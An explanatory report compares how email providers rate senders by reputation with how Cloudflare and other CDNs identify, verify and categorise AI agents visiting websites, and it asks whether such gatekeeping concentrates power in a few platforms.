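# Gatekeeping AI agent traffic by reputation and the concentration of platform power

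## How email reputation works

Email reputation is a rating that a mail receiver gives a sender based on the sender's past behaviour. The large mailbox providers, such as Google and Microsoft, all keep these ratings and use them to help decide whether a message reaches the inbox, goes to the spam folder or is rejected.

When email began, anyone who ran a mail server could write to any address without permission or prior agreement. Spammers took advantage, and by 2006 industry estimates put spam at more than 80 per cent of all email. Reputation was the remedy that lasted, with receivers still accepting mail from strangers but keeping records of how each sender had behaved.

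Any filter of this sort will sometimes treat a legitimate sender as abusive, an error called a false positive. Where a few companies receive much of the world's mail, one company's false positive can cut a sender off from a large part of the public. The same problem is now arising on the web with AI agents, which are programs driven by an AI model that visit sites and take actions for a person. Content delivery networks (CDNs), companies whose servers stand between websites and their visitors and can block visitors on a site's behalf, are building systems to identify and approve these agents and rate how far they can be trusted. Email is the best place to start in judging whether those systems would let a few platforms decide which AI systems may act online, because email receivers have been rating and refusing senders for almost thirty years.

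### The path of a message

Someone who self-hosts email runs their own mail server instead of using a mailbox provider. In this example, the server has the internet address 192.0.2.99, sends mail for the domain example.org, and has one message to deliver to a Gmail user.

The sending server first has to find Google's mail server. It queries the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that links internet names to addresses, for gmail.com's MX ("mail exchanger") record, which names the machines that accept mail for that domain. The sending server then connects to one of them. Nobody at Google has approved the sending server in advance, but the connection reveals its address, and Google's first checks use only that address.

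One check is whether the sending IP address looks like it belongs to a proper mail server. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require a pointer record, a DNS entry that maps the address to a hostname, and the hostname must map back to the same address. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* for senders to Outlook.com also require valid reverse records, and Microsoft may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, which internet providers assign temporarily to home customers.

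Then comes the blocklist. A blocklist is a list of addresses or domains that receivers refuse or treat with suspicion; an allowlist is the reverse. List operators publish through DNS, so any mail server can consult a list with an ordinary lookup. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, sets out the method. The receiving server takes the sender's address, reverses the order of its four numbers and adds the name of the list. For 192.0.2.99 and a list at bad.example.com, it looks up:

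`99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`

The lookup returns an address record, by convention 127.0.0.2, if the sender is on the list, and nothing if it is not. The returned address is only a flag and does not lead to a real machine. A text record can give the reason for the listing, and mail servers often copy that text into the error message they return to the sender. DNS names run from the specific to the general, so reversing the address lets an operator list a whole block of 256 neighbouring addresses with the single entry `*.2.0.192.bad.example.com`.

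Many servers check an address against several lists in turn. They reject the connection at the first hit on a blocklist and accept it at the first hit on an allowlist. They also accept it if the address is on none of the lists, which Levine calls the usual case for legitimate mail. Other servers combine the results into a score. Google seems to do something like this, since it warns in its guidelines only that mail from blocklisted addresses is more likely to be marked as spam.

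As Levine points out, anyone who consults a list hands part of their server's management to the list's operator, and the operator can change policy at any time. Some operators have shut down a list by listing every address on the internet, which would make all mail look blocklisted to any server still using it. DNS-based lists are also used to control access to websites, as Lewis and Sergeant (2012) mention in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*.

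If the receiver keeps the connection open, the sending server transmits the message, and the receiver then checks the domain rather than the server's address. An email carries two sender names. One is in the "envelope", the commands that the two servers exchange, and the other is in the From line that the reader sees. The basic protocol doesn't stop a sender from using somebody else's domain in either place. Sender authentication, a set of published records and signatures, partly solves this problem.

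The simplest piece is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). A domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail, and the receiver checks the connecting address against the list for the domain in the envelope. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a private key, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key in DNS. Yahoo's *FAQs* for senders explain that a valid signature ties the message to the signing domain and shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

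Neither check looks at the From line. If a fraudster publishes a valid SPF record for their own domain and sends a message with a bank's domain in the From line, SPF passes because the envelope domain and the sending IP address agree. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, eds., 2026), the current standard for catching this, requires SPF or DKIM to pass for a domain that is "aligned" with the one in the From line. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment requires only that both belong to the same organisation, as mail.example.org and example.org do. The bank's domain and the fraudster's are not aligned, so the message fails. The bank can publish a preference for whether failing messages are left alone, quarantined or rejected, but the receiver can ignore it. DMARC does not cover lookalike domains or misleading display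 names, so a fraudster who registers a near-copy of the bank's domain can still pass.

If the message from example.org passes every check, Google knows with fair confidence which domain sent it, and its filter can apply whatever the company has recorded about the address and the domain, which are rated separately. *Deliverability for the rest of us* (Scott, 2019), an account from the small mail host Purelymail, reports that every provider keeps its own ratings, so a self-hoster who has earned good standing at Gmail has to start again at Outlook. Yahoo's listed factors include the reputation of the address, the domain, the sender, the links in the message, and the autonomous system, the larger network that the address belongs to. A 2024 version of Google's help pages described the reputation of the address as just one of thousands of signals.

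Part of a sender's rating depends on things the sender can't control. Google warns that the activity of any sender on a shared address affects the reputation of all the others. *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, argues that a self-hoster can set up the three authentication records without much trouble, and that the real obstacle may be other customers in the same address range, whose behaviour can get the whole range blocklisted. *RepuScore* (Singaraju and Kang, 2007) had already made much the same objection to rating addresses at all, and added that an organisation that moves to a new hosting company leaves its good record behind with the old address.

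Google's server then delivers the message to the inbox, files it in the spam folder or refuses it. A refusal comes with a code that begins with 4 if the failure is temporary and the sending server may try again later, or with 5 if it should give up. A message filed as spam produces no error code because, under the protocol, the receiver has accepted it. The sender hears nothing more unless the recipient happens to check the folder, so a refusal is more useful to someone trying to find out why their mail goes unanswered.

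### Why proof of identity is not enough

Authentication establishes which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. Herr and Levine state that a DMARC pass carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner. A spammer can register a domain, publish all three records correctly, and pass every check.

Spammers were among the early adopters of sender authentication, as Singaraju and Kang noted in 2007. Meng Weng Wong, who was executive director of the SPF Council, included a chapter for spammers in *Meng's White Paper on Sender Authentication Deployment*. The chapter's headings advise them to publish SPF, sign with DomainKeys (the forerunner of DKIM), stop forging random domains and buy their own.

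Authentication makes email reputation possible, and receivers use that reputation to judge mail. An article in eWeek argued that spammers who publish authentication records help their opponents. Once a spammer signs its mail, receivers can link the spam to a name and keep a record against it. Herr and Levine also recommend that messages failing DMARC not affect the reputation of the domain in their From line, so that impersonators cannot harm the domains they imitate.

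Spammers can still take advantage of another domain's good reputation. In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen describe spammers who opened thousands of accounts at free mail services, because mail from those services carries valid authentication and comes from a reputable domain. The sign-up pages used puzzles to block automated programs, so the spammers got people to solve them, some of whom were paid and some of whom didn't know what they were solving.

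### From shared lists to private scores

The first blocklist dates from 1997, when two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, kept a list of addresses that had sent them spam or otherwise annoyed them. Word of the list spread, according to Levine, and they at first distributed it as a feed that network managers could load into their routers to drop all traffic from the listed addresses. Many managers wanted to block only mail, so the two devised a way to check the list by DNS lookup, which soon overtook the feed. Other people started competing lists or lists that covered other categories of address. One study that Singaraju and Kang cite found that two or more lists in combination correctly identified only half of spam.

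Sender authentication arrived in the following decade and gave receivers something more reliable than an address to rate. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail, an early user, identified the sending domain with SPF and DomainKeys and then used a simple formula to classify it as spammy or not. Since few domains published records at the time, Google also guessed which addresses belonged to which domain. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a reader's summary of the paper for a mailing list, reports that this let Google tie about 74 per cent of legitimate mail to a domain, but only about 40 per cent of spam.

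A domain's score runs from 0 if it sends only spam to 100 if it sends none. A domain with 980 wanted messages out of 1,000 scores roughly 98. Google judged which messages were wanted from its automatic classifier's past decisions and from users' clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. It treated everything from a domain below a low threshold as spam and let through everything from a domain above a high one. Metro uses 5 and 80 as example thresholds. Only mail from domains in between went on to a statistical filter.

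Taylor, quoted in Buchheit's (2007) *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, reports that the reputation scores of spammy domains cluster around zero, while the rest are spread more loosely between 90 and 100, except for a few legitimate bulk senders that score lower because of careless practices. The auction site eBay scored 98.2, enough for Gmail to put it on an allowlist. Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, was arguing against a plan by five large American internet providers to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He held that a good reputation system could give any honest bulk sender the same reliability at no cost, without punishing the non-profits, mailing lists and start-ups that could not pay.

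The formula contains a loop, because the classifier's verdicts affect the score and the score affects how the next message is handled. Users can break the loop by correcting mistakes, but only if they see them, and Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen admit that a large number of users hardly ever look in the spam folder to report false positives. They also take the fact that users rarely feel a need to check that folder as a sign that the filter seldom errs. These two statements are in tension, because if a wrongly filtered sender's recipients never look, they make no corrections and the error goes uncounted. Better evidence on error rates has to come from sources other than user reports.

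Other providers adopted similar systems. MAAWG (2009), an industry working group against messaging abuse, wrote that most large service providers were using reputation technology. Spamhaus, which runs some of the best-known blocklists, says it became the standard method of spam filtering in about 2010 (*How does email reputation work?*, 2022). Spamhaus also reports that filtering has since come to rely more on the reputation of domains and content and less on that of addresses.

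After this shift, the ratings were no longer public. Anyone can look up an address on a public blocklist, but a mailbox provider controls who sees its scores. In 2007 Buchheit hoped that Google would publish its scores, and a developer of the free spam filter SpamAssassin replied that his project would love to use them. Google had a reason to withhold them. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen observe that spammers regularly test whether their messages get through and would benefit from access to the computed scores. Google later gave senders a coarse view through Postmaster Tools, its dashboard for people who send mail to Gmail, which graded reputation as bad, low, medium or high. Google said its servers would almost always reject mail from senders graded bad or mark it as spam.

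### The rules for bulk senders

Mailbox providers infer a sender's reputation from its past behaviour. In 2024 Google and Yahoo added rules that are more like entry requirements, aimed mainly at bulk senders, and Microsoft followed in 2025. The three sets of rules overlap heavily.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | 5 May 2025 |
| Who counts as a bulk sender | Close to 5,000 messages or more in 24 hours to personal Gmail accounts | "Significant volume"; Yahoo gives no number | About 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com and Microsoft's other consumer addresses |
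| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and aligned DMARC | SPF, DKIM and aligned DMARC | SPF, DKIM and aligned DMARC |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, never 0.3% or more | Limit of 0.3% | No figure in the rules |
| Marketing mail | One-click unsubscribe | One-click unsubscribe | Clear and easy unsubscribe |

Google and Microsoft set the 5,000-a-day threshold. Yahoo declines in its FAQs to name one. The complaint limit given here for Yahoo comes from *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a summary by the vendor Palisade, which last checked it against Yahoo's own pages in July 2026.

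Google's rules are the most detailed. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* explains that all messages from the same primary domain count together, so 2,500 from a company's main domain and 2,500 from its promotions subdomain make 5,000. A sender that reaches the threshold once is classified permanently, even if its habits later change. The rules apply to mail sent to personal accounts, not to accounts that Google hosts for businesses.

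The complaint thresholds are tight. For a sender at the threshold of 5,000 messages a day, a rate of 0.3 per cent means about fifteen people a day clicking "Report Spam". Google says that rates above 0.1 per cent already hurt delivery to the inbox. Above 0.3 per cent, a bulk sender also loses access to "mitigation", Google's help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days.

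Since February 2024, all senders to personal Gmail accounts, including those below the bulk-sender threshold, have needed SPF or DKIM, a valid pointer record, an encrypted connection and a spam rate under 0.3 per cent. These are the published conditions that apply to the self-hosted server at example.org.

Enforcement has since become stricter. Google began gradually, with temporary error codes that identified the failed requirement, and in November 2025 it started to increase temporary and permanent rejections. Yahoo may send non-compliant mail to the spam folder or reject it.

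Microsoft changed its rules for bulk email before they took effect. Puneeth (2025) announced the requirements on the company's blog on 2 April, in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, and an update on 29 April changed what would happen to messages that failed them. In the wording quoted by Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*, Microsoft had decided to reject these messages outright, partly to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder". BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported on 5 May that rejections had begun. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains how senders can repair their records after a rejection. Microsoft's general policy page, however, still describes the junk folder as the first step and rejection as the second.

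For now, the rules do not cover business mail on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said in a reply to a reader under the announcement that companies have complex mail flows that can break DMARC, and that it aims to move towards stricter authentication over time. All three providers currently accept a DMARC record with the policy "none", which asks receivers to do nothing about failures.

A sender who meets all of these conditions still has no right to delivery. Google accepts no allowlist requests from email providers and acknowledges in its guidelines that some legitimate messages may be marked as spam. Yahoo has no allowlist either. A sender having trouble can file a request, and Yahoo may adjust the sender's reputation after a review, but it still does not promise delivery to the inbox. Receivers' systems also malfunction. In March 2026, Microsoft was telling senders that it knew of an issue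 that might cause more temporary rejections of certain addresses.

Senders can no longer see how Gmail rates their reputation. Small operators never really could. Scott found in 2019 that Postmaster Tools showed nothing to anyone who sent fewer than hundreds of emails a day. For larger senders, Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) gave 30 September 2025 as the date from which the four grades would no longer be available. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* confirms that Google has retired the domain and IP reputation dashboards and says new ones will follow. In the meantime, it directs senders to a dashboard that tracks their compliance with Google's published guidelines. Those guidelines still advise senders to check their domain and IP reputation in Postmaster Tools.

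## How websites identify and rate AI agents

Websites screen AI agents much as Gmail screens incoming email. The company that filters a site's traffic tries to identify who sent the agent, then uses what it knows about that sender to decide how to handle the agent. The web's system is newer than email's, and most of its parts date from 2025 or 2026. Unlike with email, a site can also turn an agent away simply for being an agent, however well it has behaved.

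Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, has published a good deal about how its own system works, so it makes the best worked example.

### A request reaches the CDN

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find and order a folding table. The assistant controls a browser on the servers of its operator, the company or person running the service. That browser requests a page from shop.example. The shop is a Cloudflare customer, so DNS directs its visitors to Cloudflare's machines instead of the shop's own server. Those machines can pass the request on, refuse it, or set a challenge, such as a puzzle or a test of the browser. The shop's server never receives the requests they refuse.

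In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed a replacement for the two signals it had long used to tell automated visitors apart, and explained why both had become unreliable.

One clue is the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting software. Software can send any name, just as a spammer can put any domain in the From line of an email. Agents that report their software accurately are hard to recognise too. The assistant in the example drives a real copy of Chrome, and agents of this kind often send Chrome's ordinary user agent, so they look like human visitors.

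The other clue is the IP address. Operators publish the ranges their software uses, and the CDN checks each visitor against them. But unrelated companies may share addresses in the same cloud data centre, everyone on a privacy service may appear to come from a few machines, and the ranges change as operators move their servers. Rating mail servers by address has much the same problem with shared addresses. An operator could instead agree on a password with each website, but an agent that may visit any site would need one for every site on the web.

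### What a signature contains

Cloudflare's answer was Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard by which a crawler or agent signs its web requests so that sites can check who sent them. (A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk, for example for search or for training AI models.) As with DKIM, the operator signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key. If the assistant's operator is helper.example, the request for the table might look like this, with the key identifier and signature cut short:

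```
GET /tables/folding HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 Chrome/143.0.0 HelperAgent/1.0
Signature-Agent: "https://helper.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796464800;
    expires=1796465100;
    keyid="h4pLr9";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=Zk81c
```

The `Signature-Agent` line gives the location of the operator's key directory, a small file listing its public keys. Web Bot Auth keeps these keys at an ordinary web address, whereas DKIM keeps its keys in DNS.

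`Signature-Input` lists what the operator has signed and on what terms. `@authority` is the name of the site the agent is visiting, here shop.example. Because the operator signs that name, a dishonest site that receives the request cannot replay it at another site to pose as the assistant. The operator also signs the `Signature-Agent` line, so nobody can substitute a different key directory in transit.

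The two numbers are times, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. This signature is valid for five minutes from 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. Cloudflare's sample code uses a five-minute window, though the example in the same post allows a little over three hours. A short window limits how long a copied signature stays useful.

The `keyid` is a thumbprint, a short code computed from the public key. It identifies the right key when an operator has published several. The `tag` gives the signature's purpose, so that a signature made for another use does not pass as bot identification. The last line is the signature, which the operator computes from all of this with its private key.

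To check the request, Cloudflare fetches the key directory, finds the key with the matching thumbprint and uses it to verify the signature. A site owner can run the same check without a CDN, and Cloudflare has published code for doing so on an ordinary web server.

A successful test shows that somebody holding helper.example's private key signed a request to shop.example within the last five minutes, which is strong evidence that the request isn't from an impostor. The test doesn't show which page the signer meant to request, because the signature covers only the site's name, and it gives no information about the person who wants a table. It also doesn't show that helper.example is honest. A company that copies websites without permission can register a domain, publish a key and sign everything it sends, as spammers did with SPF.

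Cloudflare also proposed a variant in which the agent presents a certificate while setting up the encrypted connection. Cloudflare prioritized signatures because they build on RFC 9421, a standard for signing web requests that already had several working implementations. OpenAI was already signing all requests from Operator, its browsing agent, when Cloudflare made the proposal.

### Registries of keys

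A valid signature from an unknown key is of little use to a small website. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) points out that a key, like an IP address, is a pseudonymous identity. The site can recognise a returning visitor without knowing who it is.

Cloudflare's proposed remedy is a registry, a plain text file listing the web addresses of operators' key directories. Anyone can write one and host it anywhere, and a website can load several at once. A university might maintain a registry of academic crawlers. Registries resemble the DNS lists that mail servers consult, and they carry the same risk that whoever runs the list will set part of a site's policy.

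Alongside the registry, Cloudflare proposed a "card" that operators attach to their keys. It can give the operator's name and contact details, the agent's purpose, how many requests per second to expect and which rules in robots.txt it follows. Robots.txt is a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch from a site, and compliance is voluntary. Operators fill in the card themselves, so its contents still need checking.

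By October 2025 Cloudflare was publishing a registry of the bots it trusts on Radar, its public statistics site. It predicted that sites would rely on third-party registries and use a common format to move their settings between CDNs. If that happened, a site could leave Cloudflare without losing its list of trusted agents, and an agent that Cloudflare rejected could look for another curator. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a critical commentary by Agent Community, instead locates control in the programme that turns a signature into a widely trusted "green light". Anyone can use the signature format, but Cloudflare owns the programme and decides who qualifies.

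### Becoming a Verified bot

That programme is the Verified list. A Verified bot is an automated visitor that Cloudflare has identified and judged not to be abusive. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, the documentation page for the list, a bot or agent must clear two bars:

- **Honest self-identification.** It must prove who it is with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses combined with a stable user agent, or reverse DNS.
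- **Non-abusive behaviour.** It must obey robots.txt and keep to a reasonable rate of requests, and Cloudflare must not have caught it evading site owners' preferences or attacking sites.

If a service breaches the requirements, Cloudflare removes it from what it calls its global allowlist. Cloudflare's examples of breaches include traffic that doesn't match the service's stated purpose, an attacker taking over the service's addresses, and vulnerabilities the operator has left unpatched.

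A November 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* also required bots to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare looks for bots in a sample of its traffic and would miss smaller ones. Google's Postmaster Tools similarly missed small senders. Cloudflare's current documentation, updated on 1 July 2026, lists the two requirements but no traffic minimum, and its August account of how it reviews applications doesn't mention one either. Cloudflare has probably dropped the rule, though neither page explicitly says so. Agent Community's undated commentary describes volume thresholds as still in force, and adds that Cloudflare delists bots whose traffic goes quiet and relists them when it returns.

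The original list was based on the assumption that one company controlled everything a bot did, so user-driven agents fitted it badly. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced a separate class of "signed agents" for software directed by many different customers. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Goose from the payments company Block, and two companies that rent out remote browsers, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. In July 2026, Cloudflare merged the class into Verified and replaced it with two labels. A **Direct** bot has a single operator, and only that operator can send requests under its name. An **Intermediary**, such as the table-buying assistant, is a service that many end users can operate.

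Cloudflare runs services of this kind itself, including a remote browser called Browser Rendering, so it judges products that compete with its own. It describes itself as neutral, and the 2025 rules offer some support for that, though only from one product. Browser Rendering did not qualify as a Verified bot, and Cloudflare's detection system always gave it a score of 1, which means the traffic is certainly automated.

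### BotBase and its automated review

Cloudflare launched BotBase, its database of known bots and agents, on 1 July 2026. Being listed does not imply approval. Lee and Elmore explain in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that the old directory listed only good bots, while BotBase can also track badly behaved ones.

Until late August an operator who applied for a listing filled in a form and waited. The number of applications a year had grown about sevenfold since 2023, and a Cloudflare employee checked each one by hand against an internal rubric. On 28 August Laxman, in *BotBase for Operators*, announced an automated process with three checks:

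1. Is the bot a duplicate of one already in the database?
2. Is its user agent specific enough to tell it apart from the others?
3. Does its proof of identity work? Cloudflare fetches the address list, confirms the reverse DNS or validates the signature.

If a bot passes, Cloudflare can list it immediately. Otherwise, its staff receive the application with the problem flagged. Operators had complained that applying felt like a "black box", so Cloudflare now shows them whether an application is waiting, accepted or rejected, and gives a reason for each rejection. PPC Land (2026), an online advertising news site, notes that Cloudflare has published no target for review times and that the history tab covers only applications made since the launch.

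All three checks concern identity and cannot establish in advance whether a bot will follow the rules, so an operator's declaration of what its bot does has to stand until the bot's traffic contradicts it. Cloudflare reserves the right to change a bot's category if that happens, and operators can now see when it has done so.

Operators also declare whether they store none of the content they collect, index it and link back, or reproduce it in full. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026), the post that launched BotBase, states that bots that reproduce content in full cannot be Verified. Site owners can express the same preferences through Content Signals, an addition to robots.txt that Cloudflare promotes, and a bot that abuses them loses its Verified status. Cloudflare has in effect made its own convention a condition of approval. The convention has less force outside Cloudflare's network.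 PPC Land reports that John Mueller, a search advocate at Google, said in July that the signals have no effect on any crawler or language model.

### Search, Agent and Training

Verified status used to get bots past most blocks, because Cloudflare's standard blocking tools let all Verified bots through. Since July 2026, a Verified bot has gotten through only if the site allows its category. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

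BotBase sorts bots into eleven kinds of behaviour, including price scraping, security testing and feed reading, and a bot can have several. Every Cloudflare customer, including those on the free plan, has simple controls for three of them:

- **Search** bots build an index in order to answer questions about the site later.
- **Agent** bots act for a person, usually in real time. They include the fetcher that ChatGPT uses to read a page during a conversation, and AI models that drive a browser.
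- **Training** bots collect content to train or fine-tune a model.

Site owners can block each category on all pages, only on pages with ads, or not at all, according to Cloudflare's July change log (2026). Many owners never change such settings, so the default applies to their sites.

Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, newly added domains would by default allow Search traffic and block Agent and Training traffic on pages that display ads. It reasoned that an ad shows the owner wants a human to look at the page. The default also covers new websites from existing customers, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Lacsina reported the change for Gulf News on 15 September in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*.

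If shop.example joined Cloudflare in October 2026, shows ads on its product pages and has kept the default settings, Cloudflare will block the assistant from those pages, even though the assistant signs every request and has a clean record. If the shop shows no ads, this default does not affect the assistant. Mail filters have no direct equivalent, since Gmail rates a newsletter by how its sender behaves and doesn't refuse newsletters as a class.

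The default also complicates Cloudflare's promise that honest bots will get more access. A declared agent is easy to block on pages with ads, but no category rule applies to one that passes for an ordinary Chrome user. Whether declaring itself gets an agent more access therefore depends on how reliably Cloudflare catches undeclared agents, which face blocking on far more pages once caught, and on how many site owners let agents in. Cloudflare described a similar incentive in July, when it argued that search companies using a single crawler for both search and training gain an unfair advantage, and that the disadvantage to newer companies pushes them towards evasion.

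Cloudflare changed its plans for those mixed crawlers twice between July and September. In July it planned to apply the strictest relevant rule, so from 15 September a site that blocked Training would also have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's search crawlers. In August it exempted mixed crawlers that met four disclosure requirements (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, PPC Land). On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation for mixed crawlers and a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reported that Cloudflare had abandoned the block on Googlebot. A site's refusal of training now becomes a robots.txt rule, which Microsoft's Bing plans to honour from early 2027.

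Rijo's figures suggest why. About 17 per cent of Cloudflare sites block AI training, but fewer than 1 per cent block search. Most owners who refused training evidently still wanted Google to find them, which the July plan would have prevented. A small agent operator has no comparable hold over site owners, since few would notice if its agents stopped visiting.

### Rating behaviour after approval

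Cloudflare's bot team separates risk from trust. Lee and Elmore describe risk as the chance that a particular request is harmful, which can change from moment to moment, and trust as something that builds over time from reputation. In their example, a doorbell that rings repeatedly late at night is alarming until the door camera shows your best friend from next door.

When visitors don't identify themselves, Cloudflare has to judge their sessions. One of its tools, Precursor, adds a script to a site's pages that tracks a visitor's behaviour throughout the visit, including how the cursor speeds up, slows down and corrects itself. Lee and Elmore counted 206 million Precursor evaluations on 73,438 sites in one day. They found that suspicious behaviour often starts partway through a visit. They also found that many sessions pass from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper hands the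 checkout to an assistant, so these sessions can't be classed simply as bot or human.

Cloudflare also plans to make some of its refusals unpredictable, because a bot that always receives the same error can experiment until it finds a way through. Google gave a similar reason for hiding its mail scores from spammers. One of Cloudflare's new options would answer suspected bots at random with a block, a challenge or normal access. Others would serve them machine-written pages or false prices. Lee and Elmore expected these tools to arrive towards the end of 2026, with each site owner choosing whether to use them. An honest agent that Cloudflare has misjudged would have trouble interpreting a random answer and might not detect the problem for some time.

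Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), published on 16 October, describes a planned system for rating whether approved bots keep respecting site owners' wishes. The system measures whether a bot obeys robots.txt and whether it slows down after a site answers with HTTP 429, the standard code for "too many requests". Each bot gets a trust band, a graded range showing how consistently it complies, along with the behaviour behind the grade. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (2026), the system is meant to replace one-off decisions, such as Cloudflare's removal of the AI search company Perplexity from the Verified bots list in 2025, with continuous monitoring.

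Cloudflare runs the system internally, but customers can't use it yet. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar and later to let each customer choose a threshold and treat Verified bots that fall below it differently. It hasn't set a date for either.

If Cloudflare publishes the bands, they will be more open than Gmail's reputation grades, which Google showed only to the sender being graded. The signals are also more objective than a mail reader's click on "Report Spam", but they contain a loop like the one in Google's early formula. Cloudflare's *Say it once* describes a feature, available since August, that can write a site's robots.txt rules from the owner's settings, using BotBase's categories to decide which bots to name. If Cloudflare wrongly filed the table-buying assistant under Training, sites that refuse training would then list it in robots.txt, and its trust band could fall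 if it kept visiting them. The main safeguard is the operator's chance to correct its BotBase entry.

### The person behind the agent

With an Intermediary, unlike a search crawler, a site also has to consider whether it trusts the users behind the agent. The shop may trust helper.example but not all of the assistant's customers, and if one of them uses it to test stolen cards, blocking the assistant also blocks the others. Cloudflare calls the chain from site to operator to user "transitive trust". Position papers in AI research had raised the same issue by 2025. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, argues that third parties must be able to verify who delegated authority to an agent.

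One of several partial solutions is to give each business customer its own key. Amazon's AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run agents, at first signed everything with a single service key. According to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to give each customer its own key once Web Bot Auth matures. A site could then block one company that uses AgentCore without blocking the others, but it still couldn't distinguish individual users.

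Another method adds a line called `Forwarded` to the request, in which an intermediary names the party it is acting for. An entry like `for="openai"` would let a site apply its rule about OpenAI to a request that arrives through another company's platform. Cloudflare was still experimenting with this in July 2026. It conceded that such a system might not reach beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

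In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools that let site owners see and control visits from personal agents. A day later, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) listed 14 problems that agents cause for websites. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, summarises its central rule, which is that users and sites should have the same relationship and the same security duties whether or not an agent stands between them. Cloudflare points out that a site could once refuse all intermediaries and ask people to turn them off, but that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents. It does not say when that will happen. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching its customers' sites is automated, but that figure includes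 every sort of bot.

The most concrete of the November measures is the hashed user ID. Cloudflare computes it by running a username through a hash function, which produces a code that is hard to reverse. The codes are specific to each domain, so two sites cannot compare them to track a person across the web. If one customer of the assistant abuses shop.example, the shop can act against that customer's code without affecting the assistant's other users. Because the code derives from a username, it presumably helps only when the agent logs in to an account, not when a visitor reads articles anonymously. Cloudflare first offered the IDs in early access to its Enterprise bot-management customers.

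The less concrete proposal is the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which Cloudflare says will take open standards for agent identity to the standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members. The proposals deal with agents that run on an operator's servers, and Cloudflare treats agents on a person's own computer, such as the open-source OpenClaw, as a separate matter. People who run their own agents, much like people who host their own email, have no large company to vouch for them.

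The table sorts Cloudflare's measures by how far they had got by early December 2026 and by who makes the decision.

| Measure | Status | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Verified status | Running | Cloudflare |
| BotBase categories | Running | Operators declare them; Cloudflare can change them |
| Search, Agent and Training controls | Running | Site owner |
| Agent and Training blocked on ad pages of new domains | Default since 15 September 2026 | Cloudflare, unless the owner changes the setting |
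| Hashed user IDs | Running, first for Enterprise customers | Site owner |
| `Forwarded` line naming the party behind a request | Experimental | Operators supply it; site owners apply their own rules |
| Trust bands | Internal only; publication and thresholds planned, no date | Cloudflare sets the band; the site owner would set the threshold |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Announced in November 2026 | Coalition, members not named |
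| A way for operators to ask sites for access | Long-term goal | Site owner |

### Other companies and the IETF

Other large companies are adopting some of the same methods. Amazon Web Services is involved mainly as a host of agents, through AgentCore. It signs their requests, so any CDN that checks the signatures can recognise them. Akamai, another large CDN, could read the signatures as easily as Cloudflare because the format is public. But verified status and trust bands belong to Cloudflare, so an agent's good record there would not automatically carry over to a site behind Akamai, just as a mail sender's good standing at Gmail does not carry over to Outlook.

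Google, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify are developing PACT (Private Access Control Tokens) to verify legitimate traffic without tracking people, as Constantin (2026) reported in June in *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, explains that a site that already knows a customer, from a login or past purchases, can issue an anonymous token, which the customer's agent can present at other sites. Whether a site accepts the agent would then depend on the user's standing instead of the agent's own. This could help a little-known agent whose user has a purchase history somewhere, but it would do less for a user who has none. Galilee and colleagues present PACT and Web Bot Auth as open standards that anyone can implement, and describe Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack".

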